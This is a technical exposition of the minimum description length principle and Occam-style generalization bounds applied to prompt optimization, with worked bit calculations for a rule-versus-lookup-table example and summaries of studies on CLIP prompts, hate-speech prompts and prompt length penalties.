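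Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978 in *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) sums it up as the view that the shortest description of data is also the best explanation of it. The reasoning is that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line program can print it. The other records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence.

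Most explanations fit their data imperfectly, so Rissanen's original version uses a two-part code. For a hypothesis H and data D, the total is

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. A more detailed hypothesis usually raises the first term and lowers the second. The principle selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum.

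### A grammar that memorizes

De Marcken (1996), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, has a small example in which one hypothesis does nothing but memorize. A learner receives the string "themanonthemoon", without spaces, and has to work out which words it contains. A grammar here is a list of words, each with its own codeword of a few bits. Every grammar includes the single letters at no charge, but it has to spell out any longer word using the codewords of its letters. De Marcken compares three grammars:

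| Words in the grammar | Bits to spell the longer word | Bits to write the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters only | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Letters and "the" | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Letters and the whole string as one word | 44 | 4 | 48 |

The memorizing grammar encodes the whole string as a single four-bit codeword, so it would easily score best on fit alone. Its overall score is worse because the grammar itself must contain the string, which adds to the description length. Adding "the" to a grammar saves bits because the word occurs twice in the string.

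The margin of two bits is too small to show that "the" is a word, especially since de Marcken leaves out some of the bits a full description would need, such as those stating which codeword belongs to which word. The ranking also depends on how often the string is repeated. If the learner heard it twice and the codewords stayed the same, the memorizing grammar would need 52 bits and the one with "the" would need 68. A two-part code therefore penalizes memorizing only when the memorized material is used too rarely to save as many bits as it takes to store.

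### The two parts of an instruction's cost

For an instruction I and demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the two-part code is

L(I) + L(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ, I)

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver the outputs. The receiver already has the inputs and the executor, so the sender transmits the instruction, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to recover every output exactly. The message length excludes the inputs because, as Grünwald explains for the similar case of fitting a curve, any code for them would add the same number of bits to every hypothesis.

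The second part comes from the executor's probabilities. An outcome to which the executor gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one eighth costs three. For an executor M, the second part is

Σᵢ −log₂ P_M(yᵢ | I, xᵢ)

which is the executor's negative log-probability of the right outputs. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, explains where such lengths come from. The receiver must be able to tell where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. That makes short codewords scarce: if 2 to the power of minus its length is computed for every codeword, the sum cannot exceed one. An efficient code reserves the short ones for probable outcomes. Real codewords have a whole number of bits, but since only the lengths matter for comparing hypotheses, the calculation can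 keep fractions.

This measure differs from execution accuracy even before it adds the length of the instruction. If an executor always writes its most probable answer, a right answer gets full marks for accuracy whether the executor gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, but the first takes 0.97 bits to encode and the second 0.01. A wrong answer also adds more bits the more certain the executor was of it. Computing the second part therefore requires the executor's probabilities as well as its answers.

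### The second-letter task in bits

The following calculation for the second-letter task rests on four assumptions, none of them a measurement:

- Every token of an instruction costs log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, as if the writer had picked it blindly from a vocabulary of 50,000.
- The rule has nine tokens and costs about 140 bits. A table entry, shortened to four tokens such as "cat → a" and a comma, costs about 62.
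- Without an instruction, the executor knows only that the answer is one of 26 letters, so each output costs log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits.
- With the rule, or with an entry for the word in question, the executor gives the right letter a probability of 0.95, so the output costs 0.07 bits.

These are the totals in bits for different numbers of demonstrations, all with different input words. The last column assumes a shorter code for the rule, discussed further in the next part.

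| Demonstrations | No instruction | Table | Rule at 140 bits | Rule at 25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.5 | 312.6 | 140.9 | 25.4 |
| 6 | 28.2 | 375.1 | 140.9 | 25.4 |
| 31 | 145.7 | 1,937.9 | 142.8 | 27.3 |
| 100 | 470.0 | 6,251.3 | 147.9 | 32.4 |

Each table entry takes 62 bits to state and saves only 4.6, so every added entry makes the total description longer. The rule has a fixed length and saves 4.6 bits on every demonstration, so it is worth stating from the 31st demonstration onwards. With only five demonstrations, the shortest description gives no instruction and lists the five letters. The rule could still be true, but five letters are too little data to justify a nine-token sentence under this code.

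Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, finds the same kind of crossover by counting symbols. For six short strings such as Xa0, a plain list takes 25 symbols, while a grammar in the same notation that states the pattern would take 31. When he doubles the data to twelve strings, the list grows to 49 symbols, but a grammar with the pattern and its single exception, Yc1, needs only 39. That grammar lists Yc1 on its own line, so the minimum description length principle does not rule out listing a case that the rule gets wrong.

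Listing a case the rule already gets right, however, makes the total description longer, even if it corrects one of the executor's answers. The patch "If the word is bridge, answer r" has about nine tokens, so it adds about as many bits as the whole rule. Even if the executor gave "r" a probability of only 1 in 1,000 without the patch, the patch could save no more than ten bits, which is fewer than it adds.

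Repeated inputs change the result. If "cat" occurred repeatedly in the data, its table entry would save 4.6 bits each time and make up for its own length at the fourteenth occurrence. This is the same effect as hearing "themanonthemoon" twice. When many inputs repeat, a two-part code may therefore be shorter with a partial table, even though the table is useless for other words.

### How the choice of code decides small cases

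The figure of 15.6 bits per token is artificial, because English sentences are far more predictable than random strings of tokens. A language model can provide a better measure. It assigns each token a probability based on the earlier ones, and the negative logarithms of these probabilities add up to the sentence's code length. If the rule takes 25 bits under such a code, an average of just under three per token, including it shortens the total description from the sixth demonstration onward instead of the 31st.

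A worse code raises the threshold. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes a fragment of a grammar with 34 characters, which takes 272 bits at the standard eight bits per character and far fewer under a code designed for grammars. At eight bits per character, the 42-character second-letter rule takes 336 bits and would save bits overall only from the 73rd demonstration, even though its wording and the data are unchanged.

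Grünwald considers the choice of code for hypotheses the main problem with two-part codes. The natural choice for L(D | H) is the negative log-probability, but the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. A theorem from the 1960s limits the effect of this choice. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print some data differ by at most a constant, which does not depend on the data. Zadrozny appeals to this result when he says that the measure is invariant with respect to the language of representation. The constant hardly matters for large data sets. But here the rule takes 140 bits under one code and 25 under another. That difference of 115 bits is larger than anything the data could contribute, since listing the five letters takes only 23.5 bits.

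The code cannot give every instruction a short description. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have a description of k bits or fewer, so no more than about 34 million instructions can have descriptions of 25 bits or fewer. But someone who designs the code after reading the demonstrations can give a short description to an instruction they favour. Galbrun notes that hand-made codes for hypotheses invite accusations of "putting your fingers on the scale". The defence is to fix the code before looking at the data.

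Grünwald answers the objection that the choice of code is arbitrary by saying that later versions of the minimum description length principle do not allow just any code. For many families of statistical models, such as curves with a fixed number of parameters, they determine one code for the whole family, with no need to describe a hypothesis separately. He concedes that some subjectivity remains when the set of hypotheses is infinite. The set of English instructions is infinite, and nobody has a canonical code for it, so an instruction's reported description length means little unless the code is also stated.

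Computing L(I) with the model that wrote the instruction, conditioned on the prompt that produced it, is a mistake because that prompt contains the demonstrations, and text copied from a prompt is easy to predict. If the model gives each copied token a probability of 0.95, the twenty tokens of a five-entry table take 1.5 bits in total, and the table appears to describe five letters in about two bits instead of 23.5. The receiver could not decode such a message, because decoding it requires the outputs that the sender is trying to transmit. The model's probability for an instruction after reading the pairs also reflects how well the instruction fits them, so adding the second part would count the fit twice.

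A code may depend on the inputs, since the receiver already has them. With such a code, the word "cat" in a table entry takes almost no bits, but the letter "a" still takes 4.7 bits unless the code can predict second letters. The entry then adds at least as many bits as it saves. The choice of code therefore affects the figure of 31 demonstrations much more than it affects the conclusion that a table of distinct inputs saves no bits overall.

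### What the executor already knows

The second part of the code depends on the executor as much as on the instruction. "Translate into French" is only a few tokens long, and it makes French outputs much shorter to encode for an executor that knows French. For one that doesn't, it barely shortens them, and an instruction that shortened them as much would have to include a dictionary and a grammar. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about learning in general. A learner can have any amount of built-in knowledge about a task, and this changes how long a description of a solution has to be.

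Strictly, the description length should also include that knowledge. A receiver without the executor would need a copy of it, and a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. No set of demonstrations in this field is nearly large enough for the bits saved to offset that. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier claims that language models compress data better than programs such as gzip, because these claims left out the size of the model. A comparison of two instructions for the same executor can leave out the executor's size, since it adds the same amount to both. The size matters in a comparison between executors, where a larger model may need a shorter instruction only because it already contains the rest of the information.

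Because description length depends on the executor, an instruction that is a short description for a model may mislead a human reader. InstructGPT often wrote the correct plural when told to add an "s". With InstructGPT as the executor, that false rule is short and leaves few of the plurals unexplained, so a two-part code would rate it highly. A person who took the rule literally would write "lifes". If the instruction is meant to inform a person, its description length should be relative to what that person knows, which is much harder to measure than a model's log-probabilities.

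### Pricing copied demonstrations

As a piece of text, candidate B is expensive. Its 26 tokens cost about 406 bits at 15.6 bits each, nearly three times as much as the rule. Most of these bits pay for words that the receiver already has, and the price takes no account of how well an executor learns from the pairs. Prequential coding, a name that combines "predictive" and "sequential", prices them more fairly. It has no separate hypothesis. The sender encodes each output using the probability that the executor gives it after seeing only the earlier pairs:

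L_preq = Σᵢ −log₂ P_M(yᵢ | xᵢ, x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

After decoding the first output, the receiver has one complete pair, puts it into the executor's prompt and obtains the same probabilities for the second output as the sender did. The first few outputs take nearly as many bits as they would without example pairs, and later ones take fewer if the executor infers the task from the pairs.

For the five second-letter pairs, suppose the executor improves like this (the probabilities are again assumptions):

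| Pairs already in the prompt | Probability of the right letter | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/26 | 4.70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The total is 12.4 bits, compared with 23.5 for listing the letters and 25.4 for stating the rule in the more compact code. Copied demonstrations are therefore the shortest description of these five outputs. The executor infers the rule from them, so the instruction does not need to state it.

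The rule becomes a shorter description than the copies once there is enough data. Suppose an executor working from the copies gives each further letter a probability of 0.8, which takes 0.32 bits to encode, and doesn't improve with more pairs. An executor that follows the stated rule needs 0.07 bits. The rule is then the shorter description from the 58th pair if stating it takes 25 bits, and from the 524th if it takes 140. This might never happen with an executor that keeps improving, but it would happen much sooner with one as weak at this task as InstructGPT.

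If the executor reads a lookup table literally, each new word still takes the full 4.7 bits to encode, however many entries the table has. Prequential coding therefore separates the two kinds of failure by their effect on later outputs. It also suggests a demanding test: a written instruction should shorten the description more than the bare pairs would. An instruction that does better than an empty prompt but no better than the pairs gives the executor no information it could not have inferred from them.

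Grünwald calls the scheme "honest" because it never tests a prediction on data that went into making it. This protects it against memorizing, since a stored answer doesn't shorten the code until the same question comes up again. Overconfident predictions, however, can make the code much longer. Grünwald gives the example of a predictor that estimates the chance of a 1 from its frequency so far. After two 0s it gives a 1 zero probability, so if the third outcome is a 1, the code needs infinitely many bits. Adding an imaginary 0 and an imaginary 1 to the count at the start avoids this. A language model doesn't normally give any token a probability of exactly zero, but one confident early mistake can still account for much of the total code length on five demonstrations. Elmoznino and colleagues note that the order of the pairs can also matter, so it makes sense to average over several orders.

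Elmoznino and colleagues connect this code to language model training. A language model trains by predicting each token from the ones before it, and its total loss on a sequence is the sequence's prequential code length. They conclude that this training favours models that can find a simple pattern in their prompt, because a simple pattern takes few examples to pick up.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on artificial tasks such as fitting lines and waves. One group learned to predict the output for a new input. A control group learned to reproduce the output for an input already in its prompt, which is close to scoring an instruction on its own demonstrations. Both groups had to compress the examples into a short summary first, because an ordinary transformer could have solved the control task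 by finding the matching input and copying its output. With few examples, the control group still predicted new outputs worse than the first group, because it fitted needlessly complicated curves to the noise. The difference disappeared when there were many examples.

Despite this connection, an executor can miss a pattern that is there. In the same study, GPT-4 received examples from a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the player infers a hidden code from the scores of earlier guesses. It made worse predictions than a baseline that used only how often each score had occurred. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is no guide to current models, but it shows that a prequential code can be long because the learner is weak, even when the task has a pattern.

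### Why the shortest description can be false

A short description is not necessarily a true one. For example, the pairs for "cat", "house" and "lemon" fit both the second-letter rule and the rule "Write the first vowel of the input word". Both rules have nine tokens, so at 15.6 bits a token the code gives them the same length. A language-model code would give a shorter length to whichever sentence is more probable as English under the model, but that probability does not depend on these pairs.

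The pairs for "bridge" and "spoon" distinguish the two rules. If the executor follows the first-vowel rule with 95 per cent confidence and spreads the rest evenly over the other letters, each of these two outputs takes nine bits to encode, more than with no instruction. But if the first vowel of every word in the data were its second letter, as in "cat" and "lemon", no number of demonstrations would distinguish the rules.

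Yang and colleagues analyse a more serious version, in which the false rule is shorter than the true one. Their models solve nested problems, such as an arithmetic expression inside another expression. When a model can see all its earlier working, the final answer may happen to appear there as the result of an inner step. "Copy that number" is then a shorter rule than "do the calculation", and it fits the training data equally well. A learner that always picks the shortest fitting rule will choose it and fail on problems where the coincidence does not hold. More data of the same kind would not correct the choice. In their experiments, hiding the irrelevant working from the model prevented this failure, because the number was no longer there to copy.

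More data helps to rule out a false rule if the rule makes errors on that data. According to Marty and colleagues, stating a rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the bits needed to specify its errors grow in proportion to the number of examples. A crude rule can therefore give the shorter total description on a small sample but not on a larger one, as in the crossover at 31 demonstrations. They tested this with images of handwritten digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was smaller or greater than five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and its shape was the real one. The theory predicts a switch from colour to shape as the amount of data increases.

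Every image also had a watermark from a fixed set of patterns, which a network could exploit only by memorizing the set. Memorizing the set requires a long description, but the theory predicts that, with enough examples, the network will use the watermarks instead of shape, even though they may be useless on images from another source. Marty and colleagues report that their networks changed features in the order that the description lengths predicted. More data thus removes some false rules but justifies the added length of others, including partial tables of inputs that keep recurring.

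Grünwald answers the objection by treating the principle as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false, rather than as a claim that simple explanations are more likely to be true. Even if the real process is very complicated, a simple model chosen from little data will usually predict better than a complicated one, because the data cannot determine the complicated model's details. As the sample grows, the principle allows more complexity. Given data from an exponential curve, for example, it selects polynomials of higher and higher degree, which approach the curve but never equal it.

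The reply is convincing for prediction, and under suitable assumptions a short code mathematically guarantees accuracy on new inputs of the same kind. It is less helpful for finding the rule that produced the data, since "Write the first vowel" predicts perfectly as long as every new word resembles "cat". The strategy also sometimes fails on small samples in practice. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested ways to choose prompts using only the few examples provided. Selection by minimum description length did only slightly better than random choice and much worse than selection on held-out examples, and it often chose prompts that were much worse than randomly chosen ones.

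## Why short instructions should generalize, and how far the proofs reach

Choosing the shortest description may work poorly on a handful of examples, but there is a mathematical reason to trust a short instruction that fits many. Few instructions are short, so it is unlikely that any bad one among them would get many examples right by luck. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this argument into a theorem in 1987. Their limit on the error is called the Occam bound, after the maxim to prefer simpler explanations.

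### Deriving the Occam bound

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives a short proof that also applies to instructions. An instruction's true error is the probability that a fixed executor following it gets a new input wrong. Suppose the executor gets all N examples right when following the instruction, and the examples were drawn independently from the same source as the new inputs. An optimizer may have chosen the instruction because it worked on those examples, so the proof has to cover every instruction the optimizer could have chosen.

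1. Take one instruction with a true error above ε. It gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and all N right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN).
2. Choose an acceptable risk δ of being misled, such as 5 per cent. Give each instruction a share of this risk equal to δ · 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits under a code fixed beforehand.
3. Set e^(−εN) equal to that share and solve for ε, which gives (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N. An instruction with a true error above this limit has less than its share of a chance of fitting all N examples.
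4. Add up the shares. Since no codeword is the beginning of another, the values of 2^(−L) sum to at most one, and the shares sum to at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every instruction that is right on all N examples therefore satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

The bound covers all instructions at once, so it doesn't matter whether the optimizer compared ten candidates or ten million.

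At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. The second-letter rule at 140 bits has L ln 2 = 97, so it needs about 1,000 examples to guarantee an error below 10 per cent. At 25 bits, it needs about 200. If someone had fixed the instruction before drawing any examples, step 1 would be enough, and 30 right answers would give the same guarantee at any length. The 140-bit rule needs the other 970 examples because an optimizer chose it after seeing the data.

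A table with one 62-bit entry for each of N examples is 62N bits long. The N cancels in the bound, so the limit on the error stays above 43, or 4,300 per cent, however much data there is. To guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent, an instruction must be shorter than 0.144 bits per example. A table that stops growing can still meet this condition. A complete table of the ten digits takes 620 bits and reaches the 10 per cent guarantee after about 4,300 examples, nearly all of them repeats.

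With five demonstrations, the theorem's upper limit on the error rate is about 400 per cent even for the 25-bit rule, so the theorem guarantees nothing for samples that small. The poor results of description length in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* are therefore not evidence against it.

Most instructions also make some mistakes on their examples. For an instruction with k errors, Langford derives

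error ≤ k/N + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

The 140-bit rule now needs about 5,000 examples, and the 25-bit rule about 1,000, to keep the true error within ten percentage points of the observed error. This formula is convenient but overestimates the number of examples needed when errors are rare, and Langford recommends an exact calculation instead.

Copied demonstrations need a different treatment, since candidate B's 406 bits would earn it no guarantee from a few hundred examples. A code can instead identify the five copied pairs by their positions among the N examples. Whichever five positions the optimizer picks, the remaining N − 5 examples still test the resulting instruction. Dividing δ equally among all ordered choices of five gives

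error ≤ (ln[N(N−1)(N−2)(N−3)(N−4)] + ln(1/δ)) / (N − 5)

if the executor gets all the remaining examples right. This falls below 10 per cent at about 325 examples. Langford's tutorial covers arguments of this type as sample compression bounds. The same formula applies to a table with five entries, but an executor that reads the table literally will fail the other 320 examples and so not meet the condition.

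### Using a language model as the code

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this reasoning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence 1 − δ and "approximately" to the permitted error. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over instructions, called the prior. The search may then return a distribution Q instead of a single instruction, and the bound penalizes Q for its distance from P, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

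KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(I) ln(Q(I) / P(I))

If Q puts all its weight on one instruction, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(I)), the instruction's code length in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Langford notes that the bound then differs from the approximate form of the Occam bound only by a small term, ln(N + 1)/N. For a single prompt, a PAC-Bayes bound with a language model as the prior is therefore essentially an Occam bound with that model's probabilities as the code.

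In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues calculated such bounds for image classification with CLIP, which converts images and texts into vectors. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of one text per class, such as "This is a dog" and "This is a cat", and picking the closest. Akinwande and colleagues searched for these texts greedily, extending one class's text at a time with the token that most reduced the error on the training images. They describe this search as imitating an overeager prompt engineer.

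The prior was LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 that had no access to the search or its data. For n training images, the bound is

error ≤ training error + √((−ln P(prompts) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Akinwande and colleagues also calculated a bound that treats every token as equally probable. CLIP has a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens, so each one takes 15.6 bits, the same as in the blind code for the second-letter rule. These are the results, in per cent, for the larger of two CLIP models. The ImageNet texts were handwritten for earlier work, and the others come from the search.

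| Images | Training error | Test error | Bound with equal probabilities | Bound with LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 18.0 | 47.1 | 26.6 |
| OfficeHome | 7.0 | 11.5 | 60.1 | 26.0 |
| fMoW | 51.4 | 54.7 | 72.3 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 31.9 |

These bounds are very tight by the standards of the field. Earlier bounds for ImageNet, calculated for neural network weights with a data-independent prior, were 93 per cent or higher. The language model's shorter code also tightens the bounds considerably, especially on OfficeHome.

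With 20 images per class, the guarantees become very weak. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 13.8 per cent and the bound was 63.4 per cent. A standard classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had a test error of 3.8 per cent on the same task, but its bound was 259 per cent. A weak bound therefore does not mean that a method will fail, and comparing two methods by their bounds can favour the one with the higher test error.

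Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. A large neural network can memorize such labels, but here training accuracy fell along with test accuracy. The search had little room to memorize because it used only five tokens for each of the ten classes, or 50 tokens for thousands of images. A prompt optimizer for a language model can write thousands of tokens for a few dozen examples, so this experiment is not evidence that it would avoid memorizing them.

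The bounds are formally valid only if CLIP never saw the training images during its own training. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check. The bounds explain only why choosing among CLIP's short prompts causes so little overfitting. Akinwande and colleagues concede the first limitation, and also that their bounds cannot explain why CLIP contains such good classifiers.

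### Guarantees from a few hundred examples

Prompt optimizers usually have far fewer examples than CIFAR-10. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to obtain useful bounds from 150 to 300 by making good prompts more probable under the prior. Their prior is a language model's probability for a prompt after reading some preceding text, and they compared three such texts:

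- The empty text leaves the language model with no information about the task.
- The informative text, written by hand, announces a prompt for detecting hate speech.
- The optimized text is a long request for a hate-speech rubric. An optimizer chose it to make four prompts from an earlier run more probable.

A prior may depend on data without invalidating the bound if the bound is calculated from different examples. Madras and colleagues prove a theorem that lets the prior depend on m of the n examples, but n − m then replaces n in the denominator. The informative text uses no examples, so this condition does not affect it. The optimized text comes from prompts that had succeeded in the earlier run, and Madras and colleagues do not report that this run used separate data. If it used the same examples as the bound, the bound calculated with that text is not valid.

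They tested the idea on one dataset, ETHOS, which consists of online comments labelled as hate speech or not, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor. The optimizer was ProTeGi, set to minimize either the training error or the bound itself at 90 per cent confidence. All rates are in per cent:

| Prompt | Text before the prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Empty | 20.0 | 14.5 | 197.7 |
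| Handwritten | Informative | 17.5 | 14.5 | 149.7 |
| Optimized for accuracy | Informative | 8.7 | 14.1 | 163.0 |
| Optimized for the bound | Empty | 13.3 | 14.9 | 88.2 |
| Optimized for the bound | Informative | 13.1 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Optimized for the bound | Optimized | 13.3 | 10.4 | 69.5 |

The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound. Its natural log-probability after the informative text is −17.4, which corresponds to a code length of 25 bits, the same as the assumed short code for the second-letter rule. The bound guarantees at most 46.8 per cent error, which is hardly useful for a yes-or-no question, as Madras and colleagues acknowledge. They also found slightly lower test errors when the optimizer minimized the bound with a non-empty text, but the confidence intervals all overlap.

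The bounds in the table are not fully comparable, because ProTeGi tests promising prompts on more examples. When Madras and colleagues recalculated the bounds with the same number of examples for every prompt, the bound for the handwritten prompt with the empty text fell from 197.7 to 81.8 per cent. Letting early results determine the sample size also undermines the bounds' validity, since the standard bound assumes a size fixed in advance.

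### When the prompt outgrows the data

The converse problem is how badly a longer prompt can fail. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study "hard" prompts, which consist of actual tokens, as opposed to "soft" prompts, which consist of adjustable vectors. They count an example as solved if the executor gives the right output a high enough probability. With a vocabulary of T tokens and N independent examples, the solved share of the sample and the solved share of all data differ, for every prompt of up to L tokens (here L counts tokens, not bits), by at most

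(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

with probability 1 − δ. The number of examples required for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For the nine-token rule and a vocabulary of 50,000, keeping the difference within ten points takes about 85,000 examples. Langford's formula needs 5,000 for the same rule at the same cost per token, so the value of the new bound is in the proportion and not in the numbers.

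Yu and colleagues call this the first result on generalization for prompting, although Akinwande and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier. The more original part is a construction showing that the proportion cannot be improved for transformers in general. It works as follows:

1. Take a finite task with so many input-output pairs that a sample of N covers less than a share ε of them.
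2. Assign a different prompt to every possible sample. Prompts of N(2 − ln ε)/ln T tokens are long enough for this.
3. Build a transformer that, given one of these prompts, answers correctly on the pairs in its sample and wrongly on all others.

For 1,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 50,000, a prompt of 462 tokens is enough to get every example right while getting more than 95 per cent of the task wrong. The prompt acts as an index to a table stored in the transformer's weights. It need not contain any of the examples, so nobody could recognize it as a table by reading it.

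Yu and colleagues conclude that the amount of data must grow faster than the length of the prompt. They call this condition necessary and sufficient, though it is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every transformer and every source of data. Their proof uses a transformer built only to make prompts fail, but a long prompt for an ordinary language model may generalize well from a small sample. Langford proves a similar limit for the Occam bound, using a task designed so that the bound fails with probability close to the maximum, δ.

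The accompanying experiments are small and do not test these theorems. Yu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with prompts of different lengths. The longest prompt contained hints condensed from the answers to all 90 problems, and it raised GPT-OSS-120B from 59 solved problems to 77. This gain measures how much leaked answers help on the same problems. They did not try any prompt on problems outside the set.

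### Where the premises fail

Langford calls independence the only assumption that one cannot verify. Data for prompt optimization often violate it, for instance when someone expands a small dataset by rewording each input. If 1,000 examples are 100 inputs in ten versions each, they may count as no more than 100 independent examples. In that case, the limit for the 140-bit rule rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

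Fixing the code in advance matters just as much. If length is measured with a model that has the demonstrations in its prompt, each copied table entry adds only about 0.3 bits to the length, as in the earlier five-entry table. For a table with 1,000 entries, the formula then gives an error of at most 21 per cent, although a literal reader of the table would fail on every new word. The derivation fails at step 2 because the shares of δ now depend on the sample. The same mistake is less obvious when the language model used as the prior, or the executor, has seen the examples during training.

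Even when all the premises hold, the guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source, scored in the same way with the same executor. If the source contains no base-8 sums without a carry, more data from it will not reveal PE2's errors on those sums. A guarantee would also apply to the instruction that exploited the scoring of the rhyming task. Because the bound limits the average error, an instruction can meet a limit of 10 per cent while failing every time on a kind of input that makes up 5 per cent of the data.

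### Why long instructions can have the same guarantee

The derivation uses the length of an instruction only to give it a share of δ. Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), therefore argues that the proof depends on the search covering few candidates, not on those candidates being simple. To illustrate, he numbers all possible rules and considers only those at positions m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long programs, but there are so few of them that the same kind of guarantee holds for one that fits all the data.

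The same is true of instructions. Suppose a team writes 1,024 instructions of 2,000 words each before seeing any data. A code can identify each one by a ten-bit number, so an instruction from the list that gets 100 examples right has a guaranteed error below 10 per cent. The nine-token rule, at 140 bits, needs ten times as many examples for the same guarantee.

Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, argues that the 1987 theorem does not justify a preference for simple hypotheses, and he proves a similar theorem for "Anti-Occam" algorithms that favour complex ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his analysis leaves out essential parts of the definition, and that including them rules out Anti-Occam algorithms. Shalizi sympathizes with much of the reply but considers Herrmann's algorithms well defined. He says that both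 they and the original Occam algorithms depend on the chosen representation of the hypotheses.

Despite this dispute, there is a practical reason to prefer short instructions when searching over free text. The candidates are not listed in advance, and there are far more long texts than short ones, so limiting length is an easy way to keep the number of candidates small. This gives us some reason to trust that a short instruction that fits is accurate, but no reason to think that it describes the task, because, as Shalizi also notes, a false model may predict better than the true one.

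For example, among the hate-speech prompts, "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound because it is short and probable, but the executor has to supply its own definition of hate speech. With the prompt that ProTeGi optimized for accuracy, the executor checks whether a statement expresses hatred or prejudice towards a group because of characteristics such as race or religion, with the intent to cause harm. Its bound is 163 per cent, which guarantees nothing, but a reader learns much more from this prompt about what to look for.

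## Length penalties and what they reward

Most optimizers that limit prompt length do so to save money, because users pay for every token each time a model runs. These penalties are not meant to separate rules from tables, but they can, depending on how long the rule is.

### Four kinds of penalty

The simplest kind subtracts a charge from the score. For an instruction I of |I| tokens, the optimizer maximizes

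EA(I) − λ · |I|

where λ is the price of one token. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use a version that divides the prompt's length by that of the longest starting prompt and multiplies the result by 0.05. A prompt as long as the longest starting prompt therefore loses five percentage points.

A hard limit applies no penalty up to a certain length and forbids anything longer. The search for CLIP's image labels used a hard limit of five tokens per class.

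A trade-off curve lets the user decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter prompt after the search rather than before it. The optimizer keeps a prompt unless another is at least as accurate and at least as short, and better on one of the two. The user chooses from the prompts that remain. *MOPrompt* (Câmara, Luz and colleagues, 2025) built such curves for prompts that classify film reviews in Portuguese. With Google's small Gemma-2B as executor, a search for accuracy alone found a 19-token prompt that classified 87 of 100 reviews correctly, while the curve included a 12-token prompt that got 85 right. The longer prompt added only an instruction to identify whether the author approves or disapproves. The searches seem to have used the same 100 reviews that produced these scores, so a difference of two reviews means little. *MAGE* (2026) also treats token count as a separate objective.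 It reports that three candidates per round differ too little in accuracy for a useful curve, but five are enough.

The fourth kind is a written request to the model that writes the prompts. Câmara and colleagues ask for short, direct and effective prompts in their template. Both of their searches used this template, so the request cannot explain why one found shorter prompts than the other.

### The rule and the table at a price

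For the second-letter task, the rule has nine tokens and the table has 20, four for each of its five entries. If both get all five demonstrations right, their penalized scores are 1 − 9λ and 1 − 20λ, so the rule scores higher for any λ above zero.

The result is different if the true rule needs 60 tokens, as a postage tariff with several weight bands might. A table of five entries still has 20 tokens, so every λ above zero favours the table. Since the table grows by four tokens with each demonstration, the rule becomes the shorter text only when there are more than 15:

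| Demonstrations | Tokens in the table | Choice if the rule has 9 tokens | Choice if the rule has 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | Table | Table |
| 5 | 20 | Rule | Table |
| 15 | 60 | Rule | Tie |
| 16 | 64 | Rule | Rule |

The other numerical forms have the same problem. With five demonstrations, the table is shorter than the 60-token rule and equally accurate, so a trade-off curve would drop the rule. A hard limit of 30 tokens would also exclude it.

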